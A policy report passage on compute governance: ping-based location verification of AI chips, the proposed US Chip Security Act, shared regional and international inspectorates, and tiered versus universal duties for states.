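In a location check, or ping, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key in its hardware and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply takes 10 milliseconds:

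greatest possible distance = 200 km × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds therefore cannot be on Hainan or the Chinese mainland, but it could be in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia. The owner cannot make the response arrive sooner unless someone has copied the chip's secret key to a machine nearer the server. A late response proves little, because the network may be slow or the owner may have delayed it, and a chip in a crate does not respond at all. The method can confirm that most chips are where they should be, which leaves inspectors with fewer doubtful ones to check.

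No US law required such checks in early December 2026. The proposed Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed in December to include the Act in the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

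The act requires less than some descriptions suggest. A committee press release, relayed in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, says Commerce would have to introduce location verification. But ZDNet Korea reports that the act does not require companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown, and that Commerce could waive some of its rules. The March text also accepts "periodic on-site audits" as a security mechanism. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that owners could move chips before a scheduled visit. The objection is sound, but Commerce could address it by requiring random visits.

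Companies disagree about whether pings would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's representatives privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the act, that the company could carry them out, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that could estimate a chip's location from network delays. Three smaller companies that develop location technology, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, support the act and acknowledge that they would profit from it, according to Sputnik, citing NBC. No company has published a large trial against owners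 trying to cheat.

Chips that also measure how much training they do are much further off. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia built them to find faults, and Ansari considers them weak against someone determined to cheat. He cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Even if work had started when he published in April 2026, the meters would not be common before late 2031.

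Tracking would spare a small customs service most of the technical work, since the maker could tell it which shipments to hold. It would do little about chips sold before the rule or chips from makers outside the system. It would also not reveal who uses a chip, which was one of the questions in the Speedmatrix case. Governments may object if a foreign company knows more about the computers on their territory than they do. A universal rule should therefore require makers to share a chip's location with both the exporting country and the state where the chip is.

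### Regional offices and international inspectors

States can also share an authority. The Eastern Caribbean Central Bank already supervises banks for eight small economies, and the IAEA deals with regional as well as national safeguards authorities. Ten island states could set up one AI office to keep the chip list, answer the incident mailbox and talk to manufacturers. If one AI server arrives on each island every three years, the shared specialist would handle about three a year and be less likely to forget the training. But only national officials could seize a shipment or prosecute someone, so each member would still need its own short law and a customs officer on call.

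An international body could inspect the large sites itself. The IAEA made nearly 3,000 verification visits in 2025 and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). An AI inspectorate for states with no AI industry could start much smaller. Eight of these states hold most of the group's chips, perhaps 0.9 to 2 million H100-equivalents, which would fill 90 to 200 sites of 10,000 each. Visiting each site twice a year, at 78 working hours a visit, would take 9 to 21 inspectors. Detecting as few as 16 missing chips would take about 1,010 hours a visit and require 120 to 270 inspectors.

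Such a body would suit states that have valuable data centres but few specialists. However, it could not replace the national regulator, because a foreign inspector normally has no power to fine a company or cut off a tenant. Governments would also have to trust the body with confidential lists of tenants and chips.

### Universal duties or tiers?

Supporters of full duties for every state can argue that smugglers will move to any state that is exempt. Smugglers have already changed routes when one country tightened its rules, and a state below the triggers would have no permit law to stop them. But by the earlier forecast, only 20 to 40% of the states that are neither hubs nor hosts would have a permit law after ten years, and few would use it. A universal duty would therefore leave most of the same havens open. The base duty could do more by requiring a short law that lets customs hold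 a shipment when a manufacturer or the international body names it.

The time states need to prepare is a better argument for full duties. The Philippines took more than four and a half years to get from its trade law to its first permit application, longer than many companies need to build a data centre. If a state starts preparing only when it reaches a trigger, the chips could arrive years before its regulator is ready. Exporters could withhold large deliveries to data centres until the licensing system works, but that would not help if a trading route suddenly appeared, since dealers may already have the chips. Each state should therefore pass a permit law in advance that a minister can bring into force within days. This would bring a tiered system somewhat closer to universal duties, but lawyers could adapt one model text for a whole region.

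Equal treatment also matters. The five states that may keep nuclear weapons under the NPT accept IAEA inspection only at selected facilities, under voluntary agreements. The agency also inspects some of the other states more than others, but it applies the same test to all of them. It estimates how long each would need to produce a weapon and inspects most where that time is shortest. The top category is two years or less. The agency says this lets it "differentiate between States without discrimination". The same could be true of AI tiers if the triggers applied to every state. The United States and China would then have the heaviest duties, which neither has offered to accept. If they exempted themselves, small states would have good reason to reject the tiers too.

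The main argument for tiers is that they focus attention. Low-compute states would avoid work that most of them would not do anyway, and donors and inspectors could concentrate on the thirty or so hubs and hosts. Rules that most members visibly ignore also lose authority, as resolution 1540's reporting duty did after most governments stopped sending reports. Critics of tiers can reply that states neglect light duties too, since 11 still had the 1974 protocol at the end of 2025. An expiry date on the light duties would prevent much of this neglect, because a state that ignored the renewal would face the full duties and could lose its chip deliveries.

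On balance, tiers look better than full duties for all states, provided that the base duty includes outside inspection and the ready-made permit law. Their main weakness is in handling small clusters. If training methods keep improving at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the 750-chip trigger would have to drop to about 28 chips within three years to cover the same models. Universities and banks in Zambia or Fiji could then exceed it with a few servers, and their governments would need much of the inspection system that the tiers had spared them.
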